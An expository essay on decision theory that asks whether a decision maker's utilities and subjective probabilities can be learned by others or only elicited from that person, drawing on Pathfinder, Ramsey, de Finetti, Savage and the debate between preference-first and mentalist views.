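# Can a decision maker's utilities and subjective probabilities be learned by others, or only elicited from the decision maker?

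## Utilities, subjective probabilities and the ways of obtaining them

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how someone should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It needs two sets of numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A probability function gives the chance of each outcome under each option, from 0 to 1, and where that number expresses how strongly a particular person believes something, it is a subjective probability. The person multiplies the two numbers for each outcome, adds up the products, and takes the option with the largest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an option *a* is

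EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

where the sum runs over the outcomes *o*, p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the person takes option *a*, and u(*o*) is the utility of *o*.

Decision theorists usually treat utilities and subjective probabilities as the decision maker's own. The decision maker is the person whose preferences the decision should serve, such as a patient, rather than the doctor or the computer that does the calculation. But people who build decision software often get these numbers from someone else or from a data set. Whether this is a sensible shortcut or a confusion depends on what the numbers represent.

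Ana and Ben have the same condition. An operation would restore either of them to full health with probability 0.90 and kill them with probability 0.10. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the operation has an expected utility of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90 for both. Ana values life with the condition untreated at 0.95, and Ben values it at 0.70. Declining the operation leads to that life for certain, so these values are also the expected utilities of declining. Ana should therefore decline the operation and Ben should accept it, although they agree on every medical fact.

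Suppose the hospital's figure is out of date and the operation succeeds 97 times in 100. Its expected utility rises to 0.97, so Ana should accept too. A surgeon who knew the true rate could correct her, and she would have reason to be grateful. It is much less clear what the surgeon would be doing if he told her that life with the condition was worth 0.85 to her, not 0.95.

### Questions that produce the numbers

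A utility like 0.95 usually comes from elicitation, which means asking a person questions or offering them hypothetical choices, because nobody finds such a figure by introspection alone. In a standard gamble, an analyst offers Ana a choice between staying as she is for certain and taking a treatment that brings full health with probability *q* and death otherwise. She takes the treatment at *q* = 0.99 and refuses it at *q* = 0.90. The analyst adjusts *q* until she is indifferent, which happens at 0.95. The two options then have equal expected utility, so if full health is assigned 1 and death 0, her utility for the untreated condition is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. These end points are a convention, like the fixed points on a thermometer, and the 0.95 has meaning only relative to them.

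*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes a real use of the method. The three built Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes, and elicited its utilities from Nathwani, who is a pathologist. For instance, he imagined that he had Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and that his doctors had mistaken it for mononucleosis, a benign infection. A magic pill would cure him with probability 1 − *p* and kill him painlessly with probability *p*. The outcome's utility was 1 − *p* at the value of *p* that left him indifferent between taking the pill and refusing it.

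The pill works poorly for trivial outcomes, because few people can say whether they would accept a three-in-a-million or an eight-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a course of antibiotics. For these outcomes, the team asked Nathwani how much he would pay to avoid them, then converted the amount into a risk of death at his own price of 20 dollars per one-in-a-million chance. An answer of 100 dollars became a risk of five in a million and a utility of 0.999995. Such utilities are somewhat less precise than they look, because the prices implied by Nathwani's answers about different risks agreed only to within a factor of two.

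A similar device yields subjective probabilities. An analyst might want to know how strongly a surgeon believes that a file drawn at random from last year's operations will record a success. The analyst asks her to choose between winning 100 dollars if the file records a success and winning 100 dollars if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. She prefers to bet on the file when 80 of the balls are red, and on the urn when 95 are. If she has no preference when 90 are red, her subjective probability is 0.90. The urn is the reference lottery, a gamble with known odds. Because both bets offer the same prize, the prize's utility does not affect the comparison. *Modeling challenges with influence diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2010), a review of how analysts fill decision models with numbers, lists such urns among the common aids, along with probability wheels, which use a coloured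 sector on a disc instead of red balls.

Utilities and subjective probabilities can both be derived from preferences between gambles. Representation theorems generalise this by proving that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. But there are more ways to catch a mistaken probability than a mistaken utility. *Behavioural decision theory and it's implication for knowledge engineering* (Lehner and Adelman, 1990) describes a well-known puzzle about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85 percent of the cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 percent of the time says that the cab was Blue. Most people put the chance that it was Blue at about 80 percent. Yet of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 Blue and wrongly call 17 Blue, so the chance is 12 in 29, or 41 percent. Arithmetic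 can therefore show that someone who accepts the stated figures but answers 80 percent is mistaken.

According to Bielza and colleagues, technical skill does not protect people from such errors, so analysts have developed formal interview protocols. The most influential one, from the Stanford Research Institute, starts with winning the expert's cooperation and ends with checking the final numbers. It can take half an hour for each number. The reviewers consider utilities even harder to elicit, partly because the same person may give inconsistent answers.

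### How the question arose in decision software

This work became a practical problem once computers could handle large decisions. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor…*, credits Ronald Howard and James Matheson with introducing the influence diagram in the late 1970s, when decision problems were growing more complex and computers more available. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), which had circulated as a technical report since 1981, presents the diagram as a description formal enough for a computer and plain enough for people without technical training.

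An influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node: rectangles for decisions, ovals for uncertain events and diamonds for values. Arrows show what depends on what. Ana's diagram would have a rectangle for whether to operate, an oval for whether the surgery succeeds, and a diamond for her state of health, with arrows running into the diamond from the other two. The oval has a table containing the probability 0.90, and the diamond has a table containing the utilities 1, 0 and 0.95. Software can calculate which choice has the highest expected utility only after someone has filled in both tables.

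In a serious application the tables are very large. Bielza and colleagues mention a model for treating jaundice in newborn babies whose utility function has 5,400 values. Comparing every pair of outcomes to obtain them would take more than 14 million comparisons. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) reports that Pathfinder used 74,854 probabilities. The program could compute most of these from the others, which left 13,736 for Nathwani to supply. The whole construction took about 85 hours, so he spent at most about 22 seconds on each number. At half an hour each, they would have taken him nearly 7,000 hours. Because so many numbers are needed, builders look for shortcuts, and the obvious one is to use a data set or ask a well-informed colleague.

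Measuring all of Pathfinder's probabilities by experiment would have taken too much time and money, since some were as small as one in a million. For utilities, Heckerman and colleagues treated the patient as the decision maker and the pathologist as only a provider of information. Suppose a pathologist is 90 percent sure that a patient has mononucleosis and 10 percent sure that it is Hodgkin's disease. Treatment for Hodgkin's is highly invasive, but delaying it lowers the chance of survival for a patient who has the disease. Whether to treat now or wait depends on how the patient feels about those outcomes, and patients may feel very differently.

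But the utilities in the program were Nathwani's. Questioning every patient would have been impractical, so the builders settled for one representative patient and had Nathwani, their pathologist, supply that patient's utilities, since he knew what each misdiagnosis leads to. Because swapping one patient's utilities for another's could change the best diagnosis significantly, they did not let Pathfinder recommend a diagnosis. It gave only probabilities and advice on which feature of the tissue to examine next. In an informal study, the builders found that this advice often stayed much the same even under a crude scheme that scored 1 for correctly telling benign from malignant disease and 0 for getting it wrong.

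### Who "the expert" is

Nathwani had two roles in Pathfinder, and the word "expert" covers both. He was a domain expert, someone with special knowledge of facts that bear on the decision, when he estimated how often a feature appears in a given disease. He also said what he would risk to be rid of Hodgkin's disease. His training helped him picture that outcome, but his answer expressed his own attitude to illness and death.

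In other work, the expert is the person being observed. Lehner and Adelman define knowledge engineering as eliciting knowledge from human experts and encoding it for machines. They draw on psychologists' research on human judgement, which found that a simple weighted sum of the factors, fitted to an expert's past judgements, usually predicts the expert's later judgements well and usually performs better than the expert. Researchers who train machines on human demonstrations likewise call the demonstrator the expert, but they don't imply that the demonstrator has special knowledge. Ana would be the expert for an algorithm that recorded her medical choices, even if she knew little about medicine.

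People also call a patient the expert on what she wants. Calling Ana an expert in this sense attributes authority to her because she will live with the condition or risk the operation, not because she has training. Views in this debate differ on whether that authority comes from her knowing her wishes better than anyone else or from her wishes being hers to settle.

Writers switch between these senses without saying so. In Bielza and colleagues' account of building a utility function, analysts question "the experts" to test assumptions about the risk attitude of "the decision maker". This isn't a problem if the two are the same person. But in the jaundice model, doctors and parents both helped set out the objectives, so a reader will want to know whose answers went into which table.

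### What "learning" can mean

"Learning" has a similar range of meanings. In this debate it means estimating utilities or probabilities from data, and the kind of data matters a great deal.

Outcome frequencies are the clearest case. If 970 of the last 1,000 operations succeeded, a hospital that had been quoting a 0.90 chance of success should raise its estimate. Such evidence can also show that a domain expert is wrong, as it did with Nathwani. For the first version of Pathfinder, he had said that a certain cluster of cells never appears in most lymph-node diseases. While evaluating the program, he found small numbers of these clusters where he had not expected them. He looked for them in his daily work over the next year, and Heckerman and Nathwani judge the probabilities he then gave to be much better informed.

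An algorithm can also learn a person's utilities from their own choices. Suppose Ana once refused a treatment with a 0.93 chance of full health and a 0.07 chance of death, and later agreed to one with a 0.96 chance of full health. If she believed those odds and her condition had not changed, her utility for living with the condition is between 0.93 and 0.96. Bielza and colleagues describe methods that use each observed decision to rule out some of the possible utility functions. The earlier methods assume that a single function accounts for everything the person did, which the reviewers call rarely valid in practice. A later method assumes that the person has a true utility function and treats inconsistent behaviour as random deviation from it.

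The data can also be other people's answers. One method in the review takes utility functions that analysts have already elicited, sorts them into a few clusters, and assigns each new person to a cluster by asking a handful of easy questions. This saves a lot of interviewing, but its success depends on how similar the people in a cluster are. Ana and Ben, for example, would make a bad cluster. Their utilities for the untreated condition average 0.825, so a program that used the average would recommend the original operation, with its 0.90 chance of success, to both of them, even though it is the right choice only for Ben.

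Bielza and colleagues concede that the data in such a collection usually come from experts, so the process is only "semi-automatic". Even if the next patient does not have to answer standard gambles, someone had to answer them to build the collection.

### The disputed sentence

According to the paper's abstract, "utility models can also be engineered from a domain expert or induced from data". The sentence begins by likening utility models to probability models, a comparison that people dispute. Since a utility function in the paper represents the decision maker's preferences, a critic can object that a surgeon has no special knowledge of Ana's preferences, and that data from other patients only allow a guess at what she would say. A defender can reply that the surgeon, unlike Ana, has seen what ten years of the condition are like, and that Ana's 0.95 may rest on a false picture of life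 with it.

Not everyone accepts the contrast between utilities and probabilities, either. On one view, Ana's degrees of belief are as much her own as her tastes are, and a record of past operations corrects them only to the extent that she thinks it applies to her case. Some psychologists also doubt that she had any definite utility for the condition before the analyst began to ask.

Part of the trouble is that the word "can" in that sentence combines three questions: what, if anything, makes 0.95 the right figure for Ana, who is able to find it out, and who may replace it with a different figure. Even if an algorithm could predict her answer to two decimal places from her medical records, it would not follow that the records make her answer correct, or that the hospital may book or cancel the operation without asking her.

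## The view that both functions only represent preferences

According to the preference-first view, 0.95 is the right utility for Ana only because it fits her preferences, and the same is true of the probability she gives to a successful operation. If her preferences are orderly enough, representation theorems guarantee that a pair of functions will fit them. But on this view the functions only summarise her preferences and don't measure a separate strength of desire or conviction that causes her choices. Philosophers often call this position behaviouristic and contrast it with mentalism, which holds that utilities and probabilities describe real states of mind.

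On the preference-first view, declining the original operation has a higher expected utility (0.95) than having it (0.90) because Ana prefers to decline. The arithmetic suggests the reverse, that she should prefer to decline because declining has the higher expected utility. The calculation is still useful, since Ana may know what she prefers in simple cases but not in a complicated one. An analyst can use her answers about the simple cases to work out which preference in the complicated case would be consistent with them.

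### Degrees of belief as betting prices

The simplest version, from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, concerns only probability. *La prévision* (de Finetti 1937) treats a person's probability for an event as the odds at which she would bet on it. It requires only that her odds be coherent, meaning that no combination of bets at those odds would guarantee her a loss. The chapter *Probabilism* defines believing a proposition to degree *x* as being willing to pay up to *x* pounds for a bet that pays £1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. It compares this to defining an object's mass by the number of copies of the standard kilogram that balance it.

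De Finetti defined belief in this way because he was an operationalist, as *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought* recounts. He held that a concept has a clear meaning only if we can say how to measure it, a doctrine he took from the physicist Percy Bridgman. Simultaneity, for example, had seemed clear until physicists asked how anyone would establish that two distant events happened at the same moment. De Finetti applied the same test to probability, and he thought that only subjective probability passed. According to the philosopher of science Joseph Berkovitz, he denied that subjective probabilities are guesses about objective ones, because he thought that objective probabilities made no sense. On this account, neither Ana's 0.90 nor the surgeon's 0.97 is an estimate of the operation's true chance of success.

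In practice, betting prices are a flawed measure of belief because they also depend on what money is worth to the bettor. A surgeon who is nearly certain that a file records a success might still refuse to pay 90 dollars for a bet that returns 100 if she is right, because losing 90 dollars would hurt her far more than gaining 10 would please her. An analyst could correct for this if he knew her utility for money, but the usual way to find a utility is a standard gamble, which needs known probabilities.

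### Ramsey's method

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already avoided this circularity in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". His method derives both utilities and subjective probabilities from one person's preferences, without starting from a known probability.

Ramsey begins with what he calls an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth doesn't in itself matter to the person. Let *p* be the proposition that the number on some stranger's library card is even. An analyst offers Ana two gambles. In the first, she gets full health if *p* is true and life with the untreated condition if *p* is false. The second swaps these outcomes. Ana wants full health, so she would take the first gamble if she thought *p* more likely than not, and the second if she thought it less likely. If she is indifferent between the gambles, she believes *p* to degree one half. The analyst can learn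 this without knowing her utilities, as long as he knows that she prefers one outcome to the other.

With *p* in hand, the analyst can compare distances between outcomes. Suppose Ana is indifferent between "*o*₁ if *p*, *o*₄ otherwise" and "*o*₂ if *p*, *o*₃ otherwise". Each outcome has a weight of one half, so

½u(*o*₁) + ½u(*o*₄) = ½u(*o*₂) + ½u(*o*₃)

MacBride and Marion show in *Notes to Frank Ramsey* (2023) that the halves cancel, leaving u(*o*₁) − u(*o*₂) = u(*o*₃) − u(*o*₄). The analyst can therefore infer from her indifference that two gaps in utility are equal, and equal gaps are enough to build a scale.

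He sets death at 0 and full health at 1, then looks for a health state that Ana finds as good as "full health if *p*, death otherwise". That state has a utility of 0.5. The state midway between it and full health is at 0.75, and repeatedly halving the remaining gap to full health gives states at 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.96875. If Ana ranks life with the untreated condition above the state at 0.9375 and below the one at 0.96875, her utility for it lies between those figures. More halving within that range narrows it towards 0.95.

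The scale then gives the analyst her other degrees of belief. The operation is itself a gamble between full health and death. Suppose Ana finds it exactly as good as the certainty of living in a state of health that the scale puts at 0.90. If *b* is her degree of belief that the operation will succeed, then *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 0 = 0.90, so *b* is 0.90. More generally, if she is indifferent between a middling outcome *m* for certain and a gamble that pays the good outcome *g* if a proposition is true and the worse outcome *w* if it is false, her degree of belief in the proposition is

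*b* = (u(*m*) − u(*w*)) / (u(*g*) − u(*w*))

The method relies on strong assumptions. There must be a suitable outcome at every midpoint, Ana must be able to compare all of these outcomes, and her degrees of belief in *p* and in its negation must add up to 1. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Edward Elliott calls Ramsey's representation theorem somewhat incomplete and offers a new one that does not use ethically neutral propositions.

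Ramsey also gives the preference-first view only uncertain support, since someone can measure beliefs through preferences and still think that beliefs are something more. The economist John Maynard Keynes held that evidence supports a conclusion to an objective degree, which a rational mind can grasp. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive any such relations, and *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* (2006) treats this as a psychological argument. But in a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of his essay. He now took subjective probability to be a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is much closer to the preference-first view.

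### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the fullest version of this view. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived utilities from preferences in the 1940s, but as *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out, they took the probabilities as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences.

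Savage describes an idealised person who is uncertain which state of the world is the true one. A state is a description that leaves out nothing relevant. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the surgery succeeds. An act assigns a consequence to every state, so having the operation is the act that leads to full health in the states where surgery succeeds and to death in the others. The person has preferences between acts, and Savage lays down seven postulates for them. In plain words, the first six are:

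- She can compare any two acts, and her preferences never run in a circle.
- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act she prefers. Savage calls this the sure-thing principle.
- If she prefers one consequence to another, she also prefers to receive it in any event that she regards as possible.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
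- There are at least two consequences between which she is not indifferent.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the world into events so small that changing what either act yields in any one of them would not reverse her preference.

The seventh extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

Savage's proof starts by ranking events through bets. If the person would rather stake a prize on event *A* than on event *B*, Savage counts *A* as more probable for her. The fourth postulate makes this ranking independent of the prize. The sixth lets the analyst turn the ranking into numbers by comparing any event with collections of very small ones, much as he used the urn to compare the surgeon's file with a number of red balls. He does not need to know the odds of the small events, as long as she judges them equally likely. Once every event has a probability,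 Savage can find utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, from gambles whose odds are now known.

He thereby shows that anyone who satisfies the postulates prefers acts as if she were maximising expected utility, with one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its scale and zero point. If a function *u* fits her preferences, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. For example, a conversion used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), multiplying by 4 and adding 1, moves death from 0 to 1, full health from 1 to 5, and Ana's untreated condition from 0.95 to 4.8. Maximising expected utility with the new numbers leads to the same choices, and the gap between death and the untreated condition is still 95 percent of the gap between death and full health.

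The scale also limits comparisons between people. Ana's 0.95 and Ben's 0.70 don't show that the condition is less bad for her than for him, since each figure only places the condition between that person's own end points. The probability function is unique if a consequence is worth the same to the decision maker in every state of the world, which her choices alone may not establish, and if the analyst has settled on expected utility as the form of the representation.

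On what Savage called the personalistic view, two reasonable people with the same evidence may give a proposition different probabilities. He suspected that decisions contain an element besides taste "about which, like taste itself, there is no disputing", but admitted that he had no strong argument for this. He insisted only that, until someone shows otherwise, we must allow that reasoning may not bring everyone to agree.

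### Why a theory of rational choice may need this reading

Samir Okasha (2016) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that mentalism is preferable when the aim is to describe what people do. But he thinks we cannot dispense with the behaviouristic interpretation when the aim is normative, that is, to say what people should do.

A representation theorem can justify the rule "maximise expected utility" only if "utility" means the function that the theorist builds from a person's preferences. Suppose Ana has amounts of desire in her head: 100 units for full health, 80 for life with the condition and 0 for death. The original operation then offers her 90 units on average, but Savage's postulates don't require her to prefer it to a certain 80. She can be cautious about risking what she desires, decline the operation, and still obey every postulate. A utility function will still represent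 her preferences, but it will give the condition 0.95, not 0.80. A mentalist who thinks Ana should maximise the average of the amounts in her head needs a further argument.

The preference-first view has an advantage here, because it derives a surprising rule about averages from simpler rules about preferences, which Ana can inspect for herself. The size of the advantage depends on whether she accepts the simpler rules. A comment on the online post *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* describes an urn of 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Someone might prefer to bet on red rather than green, yet prefer to bet on "green or blue" rather than "red or blue". In each case she picks the bet for which she knows the number of winning balls. Her preferences violate the sure-thing principle, and no probability function fits both of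 them, because if red is more probable than green, then "red or blue" must be more probable than "green or blue".

Savage's test for such a principle is to ask yourself how you would react if you noticed that you had violated it. Some people would revise their bets on the urn. Others would stand by both bets, and for them the theorem yields no probability function, rather than a mistaken one.

Thoma (2021) does not accept Okasha's division. In *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, she argues that even people who want to explain choices in everyday terms of belief and desire should adopt the behavioural interpretation of preference. If she is right, the view may suit descriptive decision theory too.

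### Does it follow that nobody else can learn them?

The preference-first view seems to rule out learning Ana's utilities and subjective probabilities from anyone but Ana. On this view, her preferences fix both functions, so neither has correct values apart from those preferences for an expert or algorithm to find.

The last step doesn't follow. Votes alone determine who wins an election, yet a pollster can predict the winner, and the clerks who count the ballots know the result before the voters do. Similarly, even if only Ana's preferences make 0.95 the right utility, other people can discover that number. An analyst did so by asking her, and an algorithm that knew only which treatments she had accepted and refused could place her utility between 0.93 and 0.96.

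*Radical interpretation and decision theory* discusses an argument, associated with David Lewis and Donald Davidson, that an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a person could work out what she believes, desires and means. Representation theorems are central to the argument. The paper disputes it, but an outsider who wants to learn one utility needs to work out far less than that. Lewis and Davidson would also be unlikely to have found the idea attractive if the fact that a person's preferences fix her utilities and probabilities meant that nobody else could learn them.

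Ana can even be wrong about her own figure. How easily she can be wrong depends on what a preference is, and the theorems leave that open. Under the revealed preference theory that many economists favour, preferences are choices or dispositions to choose. On this theory, Ana might tell the analyst that she would refuse a treatment with a 0.94 chance of full health, but accept it when a doctor offers it. An observer who expected her to accept would have known her preference better than she did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, and this judgement explains the choice. Ana knows her judgements better than her future behaviour, though other people can still infer those judgements from what she says and does.

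The faulty step confuses what fixes the functions with who can learn them and who may correct them. On the preference-first view, Ana's preferences alone fix the functions. Anyone with good enough evidence of those preferences can learn the functions, whether a relative, a statistician or a program. Who may correct them depends on what counts as a correction.

"Correcting" Ana's utility could mean making the recorded number match her preferences, or judging her preferences by someone else's. If a clerk wrongly enters her utility as 0.59, anyone who knows her answer can correct the record. The surgeon's proposal that life with the condition is worth 0.85 to her could be a correction of this kind, since he may think, perhaps rightly, that she misunderstood the questions. But if he means that he would put it at 0.85 himself, he is describing his own preferences. Those might be evidence about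 hers if the two of them are alike in other ways, but they can't be the standard for hers, because her utility function represents only her own preferences.

So the view partly supports the critic of learned utilities. An outsider can find out Ana's utilities, but his own preferences, however well informed, cannot show that hers are mistaken. Whether a hospital should act on her preferences is a separate moral question. No representation theorem helps answer it, because the same mathematics would represent the surgeon's preferences just as well.

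### What an adviser can still criticise

An adviser who accepts the view can still tell Ana that her preferences are incoherent. Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that expected utility theory, understood as a set of requirements on coherent preferences, rules out some combinations of preferences without prescribing any particular ends.

The classic demonstration uses bets. Suppose one ticket pays 100 dollars if a randomly drawn file records a successful operation, and another pays 100 dollars if the same file records a failure. A surgeon is willing to buy or sell the first ticket for 90 dollars and the second for 15 dollars. A bookmaker sells her both, so she pays 105 dollars and gets back 100 dollars whichever outcome the file records.

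| | The file records a success | The file records a failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price of the two tickets | −$105 | −$105 |
| Payout of the success ticket | $100 | $0 |
| Payout of the failure ticket | $0 | $100 |
| Net result | −$5 | −$5 |

She loses 5 dollars whatever the file contains. If she had valued the tickets at 90 and 5 dollars, the bookmaker could have bought both from her for 95 dollars and collected 100. Only prices that add up to 100 dollars protect her, which means her probabilities for success and failure must add up to 1. The bookmaker can exploit her, and an adviser can point out the problem, without any special knowledge of surgery.

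But the adviser cannot tell her which price to change. She could lower the success ticket's price to 85 dollars or the failure ticket's to 10. Pricing the success ticket at 20 dollars and the failure ticket at 80 would be just as coherent, even if 970 of the last 1,000 operations succeeded.

Evidence enters the theory through the person's own opinions about how the cases are related. Suppose Ana regards the order of successes and failures as irrelevant, so all sequences with the same totals seem equally likely to her. Statisticians now call such events exchangeable. If her initial 0.90 has the weight of 10 remembered operations, 9 of them successful, then a record of 970 successes in 1,000 should move her to (9 + 970) / (10 + 1,000), or about 0.97. An adviser can hold her to that figure because it follows from what she already thought. If her 0.90 had the weight of 100,000 operations, the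 same record would move her only to about 0.901. Most people would consider her stubborn, but on the preference-first view the adviser has no grounds for saying she is mistaken.

Circular preferences can also cost a person money. Suppose Ana prefers tablets to waiting, surgery to tablets, and waiting to surgery. If she starts with waiting and would pay 10 dollars for each change she prefers, then after three changes she is back to waiting and has 30 dollars less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a money pump and presents it as a defence of the rule against circular preferences.

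Ana could reply that waiting spares her an ordeal when the alternative is surgery but is mere laziness when the alternative is tablets, so the two are different outcomes and her preferences do not form a circle. Thoma describes the worry that a person could always escape in this way. If she may divide outcomes as finely as she likes, no pattern of choices has to count as inconsistent. José Luis Bermúdez raises a related objection in a book discussed in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If utility only measures preference, and choice simply reveals preference, the theory cannot restrict what someone chooses in a new situation.

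As a remedy, the philosopher John Broome proposes rational requirements of indifference, which forbid a person to care about certain differences between outcomes. Waiting would then count as the same outcome whatever the alternative, unless Ana could reasonably care about the difference. The adviser could then criticise Ana's preferences again. But somebody has to decide which differences are reasonable to care about, and Ana's preferences cannot settle that, because the requirements are meant to judge those preferences.

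## The view that they describe beliefs and desires behind preferences

Unlike defenders of the preference-first view, mentalists think beliefs and desires explain preferences, not the reverse. On their account, Ana prefers to decline the operation because she is only 90 percent confident of surviving it and doesn't much mind living with her condition. Her confidence and wishes exist before she chooses and help cause her choice. The probability and utility functions represent these states with numbers, as a thermometer reading represents the temperature of a room.

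### Electrons and preferences

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare beliefs and preferences to electrons. Physicists see only the trails of condensed vapour that electrons leave in a cloud chamber, and they accept that electrons exist because their best theory of those trails requires them to exist. Virtually every economic theory of individual choice likewise contains one function that plays the role of belief and another that plays the role of preference. In a normal science, researchers accept whatever their best theories require to exist, unless they have separate reasons to doubt the theories. Dietrich and List conclude that economists should accept, at least provisionally, that people really have beliefs and preferences.

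Their main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for "mindless economics" in 2008. They held that economists should test theories only against people's choices, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how the owners lived. Similarly, an economist could use only data on choices and still treat them as evidence of what people believe and want. The term "revealed preference" itself suggests that behaviour is evidence of something else.

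Dietrich and List use "mental state" to mean roughly a state with a certain role, not a pattern of brain activity. Beliefs represent the world from a person's point of view, and preferences motivate action. If a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can explain this by saying it believes there is food there and wants to eat. If the owner then lets the cat see food in the living room, we can use the same explanation to predict where it will go next, which nobody could work out by tracing its neurons. Similarly, an outsider might not need a brain scan to learn Ana's utilities.

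Guala, in *Preferences*, finds this version of mentalism suspiciously easy to accept. If anything that motivates action counts as a mental state, economists have been talking about mental states all along, and it is hard to see why they ever disagreed. He takes preferences to be dispositions to choose. These dispositions depend on beliefs, and quite different mechanisms can produce them. A committee can have preferences in this sense, though human psychology may not explain how it came to have them. But Guala also denies that preferences are just behaviour, so he and the mentalists agree that Ana's choices have something behind them to discover.

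The comparison with electrons gives us reason to accept whatever the best theory of choice requires, and that theory may not be expected utility theory. Under a rival theory, Ana would still have beliefs and desires, but the same answers might yield a number other than 0.95.

### What representation theorems leave open

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, treat degrees of belief and utilities as refinements of the everyday notions of confidence and desire, which psychologists still have to investigate. They deny that representation theorems can replace this investigation or justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility.

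The functions that Savage's theorem derives from a person's preferences need not describe her mind. A cash machine fits the description of a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't a bank teller. Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that one plan would do it, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same functions as before the blow, although they no longer describe his mind.

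Someone who holds the preference-first view will reply that the story is impossible, because a person's preferences fix his beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem does not contain this claim. If it is a claim about how people's minds work, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to save 10 dollars on 50 dollars' worth of groceries, but not to save 10 dollars on a 2,295-dollar computer. Psychologists have found that people regularly violate Savage's sure-thing principle, and theories such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory predict their choices better than Savage's does.

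A defender of this view could redescribe the outcomes, as Ana could with her circular preferences, and say that the shopper gets a special thrill from cheap groceries, but "utility" would then mean only whatever is left of a preference after accounting for belief. The defender could instead limit the claim to people whose preferences are perfectly orderly, but we have never met such people, so we have no evidence about how their minds work.

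The extra claim might also be a definition, that a person's utilities and degrees of belief are the functions the theorem produces. Meacham and Weisberg think this definition changes the subject, even though a definition can't be refuted. Under it, people whose preferences violate the axioms would have no utilities. It would also be pointless to tell people who obey the axioms to maximise expected utility, because they would do so automatically.

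The attempt to justify the rule faces a problem because, as Okasha's argument showed, the functions that fit a person's preferences can differ from his actual desires. Suppose that, given what Jones believes and wants, drinking the old single malt in front of him has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. A puritan who maximises expected utility could have the same preferences, so the axioms give us no grounds for criticising Jones.

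A defender of the preference-first view can accept this, because she may want the theorem to support only a rule about utilities built from preferences. Meacham and Weisberg respond that such a rule only tells people to obey the axioms, which the argument already assumes they should do, so the theorem adds nothing. They would rather defend the rule as philosophers defend moral principles, by weighing its advantages and testing it against particular cases.

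Mentalists can still use a representation theorem to measure beliefs and desires. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, interprets Ramsey's result as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief. But an analyst who infers Ana's utilities from her answers to standard gambles has to assume that her beliefs and desires produce those answers roughly as expected utility theory describes.

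### Zynda's rival description

The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a further problem in 2000: even perfectly orderly preferences fail to single out one function as the person's degrees of belief. Suppose *p* is the probability function that fits Ana's preferences. For every event *E*, Zynda defines a new number:

b(*E*) = 9p(*E*) + 1

An event that Ana considers impossible now gets 1, and one she considers certain gets 10. A successful operation gets 9 × 0.90 + 1 = 9.1, and a fatal one gets 9 × 0.10 + 1 = 1.9. These numbers would not be probabilities even if we divided them all by 10. Ana is certain that one of the two results will occur, so that event gets 10, but 9.1 and 1.9 add up to 11.

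The rule for ranking options has to change too. Instead of multiplying each utility by a probability, we multiply it by b − 1:

V(*a*) = Σ u(*o*) × (b(*o* | *a*) − 1)

Since b − 1 is always 9p, V(*a*) is 9 times the expected utility of *a* and therefore ranks the options in the same order.

| Option | Expected utility, using p | V, using b |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operation, for Ana or Ben | 0.90 | 1 × 8.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 8.1 |
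| Declining, for Ana | 0.95 | 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 |
| Declining, for Ben | 0.70 | 0.70 × 9 = 6.3 |

Ana still declines and Ben still accepts. A bookmaker also could not exploit someone who used b in this way. If each dollar is worth the same to her, a ticket that pays 100 dollars for a success is worth 100 × 8.1 = 810 on the new scale, the same as a certain 90 dollars (90 × 9 = 810). So she will pay 90 dollars for that ticket and, by the same arithmetic, 10 dollars for one that pays 100 dollars for a failure. These prices add up to 100 dollars, which is what the two tickets together are certain to pay.

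None of Ana's choices or bets can show whether p or b describes her beliefs. On the preference-first view, there is no further question about which one does. But a mentalist thinks the numbers describe something in Ana's mind, and so has to say whether p and b describe it differently.

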